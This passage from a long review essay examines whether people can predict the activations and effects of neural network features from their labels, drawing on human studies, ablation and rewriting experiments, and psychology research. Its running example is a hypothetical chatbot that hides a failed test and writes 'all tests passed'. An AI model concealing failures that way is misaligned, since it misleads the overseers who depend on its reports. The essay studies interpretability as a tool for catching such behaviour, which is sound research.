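The researchers compared ordinary photographs with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that a program makes by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activation is as high as possible. Ten people who knew about such networks picked the right photograph 92% of the time when they saw ordinary photographs as examples and 82% of the time when they saw feature visualizations. Without any examples, they were right close to 50% of the time, which is chance. Many researchers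 had believed that feature visualizations isolate exactly what a component responds to.

A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. People did better with more examples, answering correctly 73% of the time after seeing a single strongly activating photograph and 91% of the time after seeing nine from each end of the activation range. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had chosen as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones.

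These numbers are an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. Out of 50,000 photographs, the correct one was among the 110 that activated the channel most, and the wrong one was among the 20 that activated it least. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and could not explain how they had done it.

The format also makes the task easier than an overseer's. A participant knows that exactly one of the two photographs strongly activates the channel and only has to choose the better fit. An overseer usually sees one input at a time and must decide whether the component should be active at all. An accuracy of 92% in a two-way choice is therefore weak evidence about a person's sensitivity or specificity.

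### Less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online participants, covering 767 components of nine networks. They analysed the 76,000 responses that passed every attention check. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network.

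None of the newer networks was easier to predict than Inception v1, which was almost a decade old. The researchers had thought that larger networks, or networks trained on more images, might be easier, for example because a large network has more room to give each concept its own neuron. The networks' accuracy at recognising images ranged from about 60% to 85%, while people's accuracy at predicting their components varied much less. Progress in AI apparently will not make components more predictable by itself.

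For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder. They kept the same examples but took the new photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the component's activations, and chose less extreme opposite photographs too. Photographs at the 99th percentile still activate the component strongly by most standards, since only one image in a hundred activates it more. Yet people's accuracy already fell sharply at the 99th percentile, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. When the examples were feature visualizations, accuracy at the 99th percentile was close to chance.

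The harder test would be unfair if a component responded to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, because examples from the top would not help people predict the rest. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 components and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong activations. This is some evidence against the problem but doesn't rule it out, since a component could respond to several things with overlapping strengths and still have a smooth distribution. Either way, the examples did not prepare people for activations outside the extremes, which an overseer will encounter far more often.

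How well people predicted a component on extreme images also did not reliably indicate how well they predicted it on the harder photographs. A high score on extreme images is therefore weak evidence that someone understands a particular component. Labels based only on the strongest activations have much the same weakness when AI models use them to make predictions.

### Answering by elimination

Participants can sometimes answer the two-choice task correctly without any idea of what the component responds to. If the nine least activating images all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can rule out that photograph and pick the other.

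In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps. For two of the networks from the 2023 experiment, they kept the least activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the exact middle of each component's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Even without the strongly activating examples, people did significantly better on both networks than the 50% expected by chance. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right 60.0% of the time, and for ViT-B/32, 46 people were right 53.6% of the time.

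In the original experiment, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, where chance is 50%. Elimination alone would get a participant about 10 of the 33 points above chance for ResNet-50 and about 4 of the 30 for ViT-B/32. Subtracting those points leaves most of people's success intact but changes which network looks easier to predict. ResNet-50 has the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 is further above the score from elimination alone, by 26 or 27 points compared with 23.

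Knowing what a component does not respond to could help an overseer recognise a false alarm, but it is much less knowledge than the score seems to indicate. For example, someone who knows only that corn does not activate a component can't say what would activate it.

People may also match pictures by their general appearance. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to a program that picks whichever new image looks most like one of the strongly activating examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71 for the early layers of ResNet-50, and less well for later layers. Simple resemblance can therefore reproduce some of people's answers, though this doesn't prove that people use the same method. Resemblance is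 a reasonable guide on ordinary inputs but is likely to fail on unfamiliar ones, where an overseer most needs to anticipate what will happen.

### Covering part of an image

Resemblance is less useful when both options are copies of the same photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception v1 and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it lowered the activation least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more strongly.

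Asking people to predict how a channel will respond when part of an image is covered tests whether they know what causes the channel to fire. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a person who thinks a channel responds to eyes and a person who thinks it responds to whole faces will make the same predictions about almost every ordinary photograph. Their predictions will differ once a square covers the eyes and leaves the rest of the face visible. In Woodward's terms, the participant has to know what would have happened if the image had been different.

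The table shows how often people were right with different kinds of example, along with two simple rules that ignore the channel altogether.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with no examples | 60% |
| People with feature visualizations | 68% |
| People with photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the most prominent object visible | 63% |
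| Rule: cover the area with less contrast | 63% |

People who knew nothing about the channel were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that the main object matters more than something like an empty sky. Seeing examples raised accuracy by only six to eight percentage points, and the kind of example made no significant difference. Even the blurred photographs, which directly show the part that matters, were no better than the others.

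Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only one to six points better than the online participants. For most channels, accuracy was close to chance or just above it, but a few were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

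The squares were all the same size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and the study examined only one network. But its result is a reason for caution about using components for diagnosis. A developer who knows that a component fired still has to find out what in the input set it off, and people were not good at this.

The test concerns what activates a channel, so even a perfect score would not have shown that people understood the channel's effects. People could not distinguish the gates B₁ and D₁ by covering part of an image, just as they could not by editing a sentence.

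### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Channels often respond to several unrelated things, which may partly explain why people struggle with them. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues instead used features from sparse autoencoders, and they avoided the elimination problem by not offering a choice of answers. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

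The researchers compared six vision transformers, which are image networks with a design similar to that of language models. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that most influenced how each network classified it. This gave almost 6,000 different features across the six networks.

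Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps that showed where in each photograph the feature fires. They then did one of two tasks:

- To test whether they knew where the feature fires, they clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected it to be strongest.
- To test whether they knew what the feature represents, they described it in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

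The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. If p is the share of the photograph where the feature is weaker than at the clicked spot, and m is the share where it is weaker than average, then

score = ½ × p / m, if p is less than m  
score = ½ + ½ × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click where the feature has average strength scores 0.5, and a click where it is strongest scores 1. Suppose the feature is weaker than average in 70% of the photograph, and the participant clicks where it is stronger than in 94% of the photograph. The score is ½ + ½ × 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.9. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that people were right 90% of the time.

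Each description received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well the description matches the strongly activating parts of the photographs, as measured by an AI model that compares text with images. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of the wrong feature would score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table gives the median scores for each network, with the click scores multiplied by 100, and people's confidence in their descriptions.

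| Network | Where it fires | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could usually point to roughly the right area, and networks whose features were easier to locate also tended to have features that were easier to describe. All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. The researchers found no significant correlation between these measures and the networks' performance on three vision tasks, but with six networks they could have detected only a very strong one.

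The concentration of a network's features predicted its click score better (a correlation of 0.91). Networks whose features fire in small areas scored higher, perhaps because it is hard to tell what the parts of a feature have in common when it is spread over half the picture. The 2023 experiment found no such relationship among individual components in the two-choice task, so the relationship may depend on the task or the measure.

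The click scores have some limitations as evidence of simulatability. The heatmaps are estimates, and the scores fell by 6 to 14 points when the researchers produced the heatmaps by another method, though the order of the networks stayed broadly the same. The study also doesn't report how well someone would do by always clicking on the most prominent object, a strategy that worked fairly well in the experiment with covered photographs. More importantly, the instructions told participants to find where the feature was most pronounced, so they could assume it was present. The task therefore doesn't test whether people can predict if a feature fires at all, which an overseer needs to know first.

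A small study suggests that it is easier to name what a feature responds to than to predict how active it will be. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to identify what two features of an image network respond to, then predict how active each would be in different parts of new images. Most people correctly identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individual results varied widely. An AI simulator given written descriptions of the image parts scored 0.66 and 0.88.

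In 6 of the 20 test images, the feature did not fire anywhere. Only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. The exact numbers mean little with only two features and 16 people, but the pattern makes sense, because someone can name a feature from a vague idea such as "water" but needs a more precise idea to recognise when it is inactive.

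### Do people know when they are right?

An overseer who sometimes mispredicts a component could still use it safely if they had low confidence in their wrong predictions. In the 2023 experiment's two-choice task, people who had seen photographs as examples were right more often when they were confident, for almost all of the networks. For people who had seen feature visualizations, this was true of at most two networks.

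People's confidence was a poor guide to which networks they understood. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 ranked last on click scores and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Six networks are too few to rule out a relationship, and the differences in confidence were small.

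The two findings are compatible. People may notice that one image is harder to judge than another without noticing that they have misunderstood the component. Such a misunderstanding is more dangerous for oversight than an error on a hard image, because the person will confidently apply the wrong idea to every new input. Some participants did confidently give descriptions that fit the component badly.

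### What about language models?

No published experiment on a language model seems to match these in having hundreds of ordinary people predict the activations of hundreds of components. The closest is the odd-one-out test by Paulo and Belrose, in which people saw five passages and tried to pick the one that did not activate a feature. Across 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the other four passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations, they were right 78% of the time. People scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

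As with images, people found weak activations harder to recognise than strong ones, though they still did much better than chance. But the participants were the researchers themselves, and they always judged each passage with four others to compare it with.

*C²R* (2026), a paper about a new way to train sparse autoencoders, includes a more direct test. Three people recruited at a university each looked at passages that activate a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B, wrote their own label for the feature, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each person did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. The criterion is about this kind of prediction, but the researchers wanted to know whether an AI model could replace the people, so they reported only how often the people and the model agreed, which was 97.3% of the time.

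We can roughly estimate the people's accuracy from that of the AI model, GPT-5-mini, which was right about 92% of the time on larger samples of features from the same kinds of autoencoder. If it did equally well here, the people must have been right between about 89% and 95% of the time. Most of the passages were probably easy, which makes this accuracy less impressive. In the paper's own example, where the label is about round shapes, only about five of the 15 passages mention anything round, and the others concern things like Facebook and American football. Someone who predicted that none of them would activate the feature would be right about two thirds of the time.

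None of these experiments tested people on passages that fit a feature's label but don't activate the feature, which people usually can't tell apart from passages that do. The participants also didn't have to predict from a label someone else had written, as an overseer normally would. So for language models, there is some evidence that people can predict when features are active on easy passages, but very little about how well they would do on difficult ones.

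## Does predicting activations let a person predict the model's behaviour?

Someone who could predict the activations of every feature in a language model, even on difficult passages, would still have to know what each feature does when it fires and how thousands of features together produce an output. Labels based on activations are a weak guide to both.

### One label, several effects

The label "the speaker is hiding something" would fit a feature that makes the invented chatbot accuse people of hiding things, one that makes it hide things itself, or one that has no effect on later layers. If all three fired on the same texts, the label would get the same simulation score for each. But silencing the feature could make the chatbot reveal the failed test only if the feature makes it hide things.

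Researchers therefore distinguish input-side descriptions, which cover the texts that activate a feature, from output-side descriptions, which cover what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Ordinary labels are input-side descriptions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from either description alone.

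They proposed two cheap ways to find output-side descriptions. One uses the matrix with which the model turns its final internal activity into a score for every possible next token. If v is the feature's direction and W is this matrix, then

token scores = W × normalised v

and the tokens with the highest and lowest scores are the ones that the feature most directly promotes and suppresses. The other method amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. An AI model then summarises either list in words.

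Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 neurons and features from four models. In the input test, an AI model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. An AI judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Input-side descriptions did better on the input test and output-side descriptions did better on the output test, often by a wide margin (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

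The two kinds of description are still usually related. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For another 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for 23 more, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The descriptions of the remaining 13 features had no clear connection.

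Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found something similar using an AI agent that repeatedly tests and revises both descriptions. The agent found well-supported input and output descriptions for 215 of 250 features. The input and output had the same meaning for 29% of these features, different but related meanings for 64%, and no established connection for 7%. One feature fires on building materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British spellings and words like "enquiry" and "whilst".

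Some of the 71% of features whose input and output sides differ may still have predictable effects. One fires on mentions of tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, which a thoughtful person might well predict. Fewer people would guess that a feature for the word "alone" promotes "disgusting" and "cruel". An input-side label is often decent evidence about a feature's effect, but anyone who plans to intervene on the feature has to check that effect.

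### Putting predicted activations back into the network

One way to connect labels with behaviour is to let the simulator's predictions take the neuron's place. Bills and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as an alternative to the simulation score, and called it ablation scoring. A program runs the model with the neuron's real activations, again with the predicted ones, and a third time with the neuron fixed at its average. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the score is

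ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

where each change is the average distance between the model's altered and original probabilities for the next token. Suppose the distance is 0.05 when the neuron is stuck at its average and 0.02 when it takes the predicted activations. The score is then 1 − 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.6. A perfect simulator scores 1, and one that is no better than a constant scores 0.

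Correlation scoring weighs every token equally, while ablation scoring gives more weight to mistakes that change the model's output. For the neuron that fires on debts, wrongly predicting that it fires at "bank" would lower the ablation score only if the neuron's activation there affects what the model predicts. Bills and colleagues considered ablation scoring the better measure, but it takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

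Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, applied both measures to a late layer of ResNet-50, an image network. Labels from three established methods had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.19 and ablation scores between 0.014 and 0.022. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, such as "snowmobile" and "ski", reached a correlation of 0.38 but an ablation score of only 0.07. Labels with higher correlations had higher ablation scores, so correlation is useful for ranking labels. It is misleading as an absolute measure, because a moderate correlation went with an ablation score close to zero.

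In the same paper, Oikarinen and Weng give a likely reason. They silenced the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images for about 31%. One neuron fires most strongly on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. People found such weaker activations hard to predict in the experiments with less extreme photographs. The activations that people predict best therefore account for only a small part of a neuron's effect.

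Even a perfect ablation score would not show that the simulator understands a neuron's effects, because the network computes those effects from the activations it is given. A person given the label "full stops" could predict the neuron's activations perfectly without knowing whether the model uses them to capitalise the next word or to count sentences.

### Testing whether a labelled neuron matters

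Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons more directly, but first they ran a stricter test of activations on 300 GPT-2 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. An AI model wrote sentences that fit each label, and the researchers searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels, and only 50% of the passages that activated them fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these labels, a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label (correlation −0.1).

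Huang and colleagues use a small example to explain how a bad label can score so well. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of the years it names. OpenAI's test used five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, and the mistake shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a hundred does, the chance of this is

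1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

so the wrong label gets a perfect score about 95% of the time.

They then tested the neurons' effects on the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If a neuron carries the information about the year, giving it the activation it has for a different year should change the answer. The researchers recorded the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", inserted it while the model read the sentence about 2023, and checked whether the answer became 2001. They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places, and counted how often the answer changed as expected. Because one neuron is unlikely to carry a concept alone, they changed groups of neurons, which they selected at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had labelled the neurons with the concept, or by how closely the neurons' real activations followed the concept in the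 test sentences.

The neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. The labels would therefore give an engineer little help in choosing which neurons to edit. Neurons whose real activations followed the concept did far better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for about 80% of the effect. This weakens the case against simulatability, because activations that followed the concept were good evidence that a neuron mattered to the model's answer, and the labels failed partly because they described the activations badly. But the useful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

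### Why activations can't settle the matter

More accurate labels would not fully solve the problem. The gates B₁ and D₁ have the same activation for every input, but forcing B₁ to 0 can change its circuit's output, while forcing D₁ to 0 cannot.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. If an intervention pushes the network's activity in a direction that ordinary inputs never push it, records of activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. To learn the effect, someone has to make the intervention or calculate its effect from the network itself.

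The calculation uses a gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when activity inside the network changes slightly. A single backward pass computes it for the whole network. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with ordinary statistical predictions, which they made by fitting a line relating each feature's activation to the model's probability of answering correctly. They used four models and simple tasks such as naming capitals and antonyms. For features that a statistical method had selected as relevant, the gradient gave an effect typically only 3% to 5% as large as the line implied. When the researchers silenced single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the line.

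The line did worse than a coin toss mainly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It used only the feature's activation at the last token, but many features affect the answer from earlier in the sentence. A more sophisticated statistic would do better, although those the researchers tried still overestimated the effects.

One of their examples is the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 9B continues with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Silencing the feature with the strongest statistical connection to the answer barely changed this. Silencing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. (They picked the example afterwards as an illustration.)

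An overseer can use a gradient to estimate what silencing a feature will do, without needing a label, which weakens the case for simulatability as a basis for interventions. But a gradient is accurate only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues amplified features to five times their highest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the predicted one by more than half. A gradient also gives the effect only on an output that somebody has chosen in advance, such as the probability of "Turkish". An overseer who silences the hiding feature still has to decide which side effects to check, and a label could help with that.

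### Rewriting part of a model in words

A person who knew what each feature does separately would still need to know how the features work together. If labels captured everything important about a layer, we should be able to replace the part of the model that computes its features' activations with predictions based on the labels, and end up with nearly the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one block of neurons in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

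1. They trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce the block's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at any token.
2. An AI model wrote a label for each feature.
3. Llama 3 8B acted as the simulator. For each of 10,000 passages, it read every label and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature would be at the last token. This took about 327 million predictions.
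4. The researchers rescaled the ratings, so that the simulator predicted each level of activation about as often as it really occurs. They kept the 32 highest and let the rest of the model run on the result.

Even with the transcoder's real activations, the model predicted text only about as well as a version of Pythia that had seen 25% of the training data. With activations predicted from the labels, it did about as well as a version that had seen 10% to 15%, which was roughly the same as replacing the block's output with zeros. Ignoring the labels and predicting that every feature was inactive would have worked almost as well. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. A second attempt with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

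When the researchers replaced only some of the features, the model's performance fell less if those features had high detection scores than if they were chosen at random, so the scores do measure something relevant. When they used the real distribution of activations for the rescaling, the rewritten model performed better than the one with zeros, so better calibration would recover part of the loss. But no version came close to reproducing the original model.

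### False alarms

Paulo and Belrose blame most of the failure on false alarms. At any token, 32 features are active and the other 32,736 are not. A simulator with a specificity of 99% is wrong about 1% of the inactive ones, which makes about 327 false alarms, ten times the number of features that are really active. The specificity they observed was only about 80%. This means

0.20 × 32,736 ≈ 6,547

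false alarms at every token.

Many tests of labels use balanced accuracy, which hides this problem almost completely. The table shows the effect of different levels of specificity when the simulator recognises 90% of the active features, or about 29 of the 32.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Balanced accuracy | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 85% | 0.4% |
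| 90% | 3,274 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 327 | 94.5% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 94.95% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 94.995% | 90% |

Balanced accuracy differs by only half a percentage point between the 99% row and the last row, but the share of predicted activations that are real rises from fewer than one in ten to nine in ten. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so a measure that weights both groups equally is a very poor guide to how well someone could reconstruct a whole layer's activity.

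A companion experiment by EleutherAI on Gemma 2 9B had the same problem. The autoencoder had about 131,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. The simulator had a specificity of about 90%, so it raised about 13,000 false alarms per token. It also recognised fewer than half of the active features. Counting only predictions in which the simulator was more than 99.9% confident didn't help, because about 170 features remained and these included an active feature just 1% of the time. Even given that a feature was active, the simulator's estimates of how active it was had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. The same kind of label had looked much better in earlier tests, where it reached a balanced accuracy of 76%.

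A computer can record the activations of 131,000 features, so an overseer would never need to guess them. In that respect, the experiments are harder than real oversight. They matter because they measure how much of a layer's computation the labels describe. If a label also fits thousands of situations in which its feature is inactive, a person who sees the feature activate learns less from the label than they might think.

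### How much can people work out by hand?

In another respect, the rewriting experiments are easier than oversight, because the simulator only had to supply the activations and the rest of the network combined them. A person predicting the output from a list of active features would also have to work out how they combine, and people are not good at this even with very small models.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run three kinds of model by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), and a neural network with only a handful of neurons. The inputs were two to five numbers and the output was yes or no. Worksheets guided participants through the calculations for the regression and the network, so they needed only arithmetic. The researchers then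 changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could look at their earlier calculations but got no new worksheet. The table shows how many of the 930 people who passed the checks were right.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
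| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For the neural network, people's answers about the changed input were not significantly better than guesses, even though they had just worked through the entire calculation, some for more than half an hour. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that takes more than about 100 operations. But only the largest neural networks in the study took that many, so the difficulty could also come from something else about neural networks.

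Long calculations are hard partly because errors accumulate. If someone gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the result wrong, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even Pythia-160M, a small language model, performs roughly a hundred million multiplications per token.

Features are attractive for oversight because they might replace many small calculations with a few meaningful steps. Whether this would help depends on how well people handle intermediate concepts. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, using sets of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat or which medicines they need. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether it would still be correct if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers made the rule sets harder by adding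 or lengthening rules, repeating terms more often, or introducing intermediate concepts. For example, a set of rules might define an alien as "festive" if it is laughing at the weekend, and then state what festive aliens eat.

Intermediate concepts increased difficulty more than longer rules did, and repetition had the smallest effect, across all three tasks and for both food and medicine. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a related report, found that people were slowest and least accurate on questions about a changed fact. People were also faster when the rules spelled out a combination of facts each time than when the rules gave it a name, which surprised the researchers.

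A chain of features is a chain of named intermediate concepts, so these results suggest that labelling features may not make the whole chain much easier to follow. The comparison is imperfect because the participants had to look up unfamiliar definitions, whereas everybody already knows what the Golden Gate Bridge is, and an expert who worked with the same features every day would presumably get faster. But the rule sets had at most five intermediate concepts, while a language model has dozens of active features in each of many layers.

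### Can better labels or stronger tools close the gap?

Some of these failures come from poor labels, and labels are improving. On a sample of 100 features, Liu and colleagues' agent scored 67% for its output-side descriptions, compared with 28% for the method that amplifies a feature and summarises the result. The agent also writes a short account of how the input and output sides are connected, which is closer to what an overseer needs than either description alone. Paulo and Belrose suggest that researchers could reduce false alarms by comparing very similar features when writing labels, so that each label includes what distinguishes its feature from the others.

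Ordinary language may limit how precise a short description can be. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether it should fire on mozzarella or on lasagne. They suggest using a programming language instead, as it is more exact. Labels written in code would be easier to test, but a compliance officer couldn't read them, and much of the appeal of simulatability is that ordinary people can do the simulating.

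A stronger simulator might get more out of the same labels. In EleutherAI's experiment, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version raised the share of active features it recognised only from 42% to 44%. Giving the smaller model each label's score from earlier tests raised the share to about 58%. Both rewriting experiments used simulators from 2024, so today's models would probably do better. But no reader can recover information that the label leaves out, so a better simulator given a label as broad as "the word *stop*" will make the same false predictions with more confidence.

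A more promising reply is that people don't need to follow every feature. EleutherAI found that with only the strongest 20% of active features at each token, the model's predictions were roughly as close to the original model's as with all of them. When features were chosen at random, nearly all were necessary. An overseer could read ten labels, but not thousands. The most active features aren't always the most influential, as the sentence about Kobe Bryant showed, but gradients can help find the ones that are. Silencing the sets of features that Guo and colleagues chose by gradient had larger effects than silencing the sets they chose by correlation.

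With this arrangement, the computer predicts which features matter and the person interprets them. This is a reasonable division of labour, and it makes good labels more useful. But the computer's prediction, rather than the person's ability to predict activations, now connects the features to the behaviour. The selected features apply only to the output that somebody asked about, so an overseer who asks why the chatbot wrote "all tests passed" may see a different list from one who asks why it didn't mention the failure.

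AI models could also do the combining. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a task in which a model predicts whether inserting a given feature at a given token and layer will change the next token, and if so, what the new token will be. A model that predicted the effects of interventions reliably could tell an overseer what silencing the hiding feature would do, without the overseer having to simulate anything. Labels alone did not give AI agents this kind of ability in the experiments on diagnosing unexpected answers, where a list of active features did not improve their predictions. The overseer would also depend on the AI model's predictions, but could check some of them by carrying out the interventions, which does not require being able to predict activations.

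## How do people predict complex systems?

Few experiments have tested whether people can predict what a neural network will do from what its parts do. Psychologists have studied similar questions for decades, using pulleys, factories and other systems that can be described on a single sheet of paper. Their participants never saw a neural network's features or their labels, so applying the results to AI components is an extrapolation, and it is riskier in some cases than in others.

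### One pulley at a time

People often predict what a machine will do by using a mental model, a picture in the mind of its parts and how they affect each other. In 1992, the psychologist Mary Hegarty studied how people set such a picture in motion, which she calls mental animation. Her participants looked at a still diagram of ropes and pulleys and judged whether statements about it were true, for example that pulling the free end of the rope turns the middle pulley anticlockwise.

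The participants seemed to imagine the parts moving one at a time, starting from the free end of the rope. Hegarty reports in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* that they took longer to judge parts further along the causal chain. They looked at the part they were judging and those before it, but not those after it. People with weak spatial skills made most of their mistakes on parts late in the chain.

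One likely reason is that people run out of memory, because they have to remember how the earlier parts move while they work out the next. Hegarty illustrated this with a computer program that animated two pulleys, five stretches of rope and a weight. The program divided a fixed amount of memory among these eight parts and could use a part only if its share was at least 0.5. With 4 units of memory, the program got all the way to the weight, but with 3 it stopped after animating five parts. The next step would have put seven parts in memory, with an average share of 3/7, or about 0.43. When Hegarty made the program discard parts it no longer needed, 3 units were enough to reach the weight.

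People can also save memory by drawing arrows on the diagram. In a later experiment, only about half of the people who could make notes did so, but among those with weak spatial skills, the note-takers made fewer mistakes. (They chose to take notes, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.)

People sometimes predict a system's behavior with a rule instead of mentally animating it. Given a row of interlocking gears, they soon notice that every other gear turns the same way, and then use that rule. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke et al., 2025) likewise describes mechanical reasoning as a mixture of mental simulation, beliefs about how the world works, and rules of thumb.

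An overseer of an AI system could use both kinds of help. Software can display intermediate results, and a good label works like a rule of thumb. But people can mentally animate a system one part at a time only if it can be broken down that way, and Hegarty points out that some mechanical systems can't be. Language models are probably harder still, because a feature can depend on many earlier features at once, which leaves no single sequence to follow. These experiments didn't test it, but people who lose track of a few pulleys would presumably lose track of a chain of features much sooner.

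### The sugar factory

Predicting a system and controlling it are different skills, and people can improve at one without improving at the other. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) provides the best-known evidence. Participants managed simulated systems, including a sugar factory. On each turn, they tried to reach a production target by choosing how many workers to employ, then saw how much sugar the factory produced.

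Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind the factory:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

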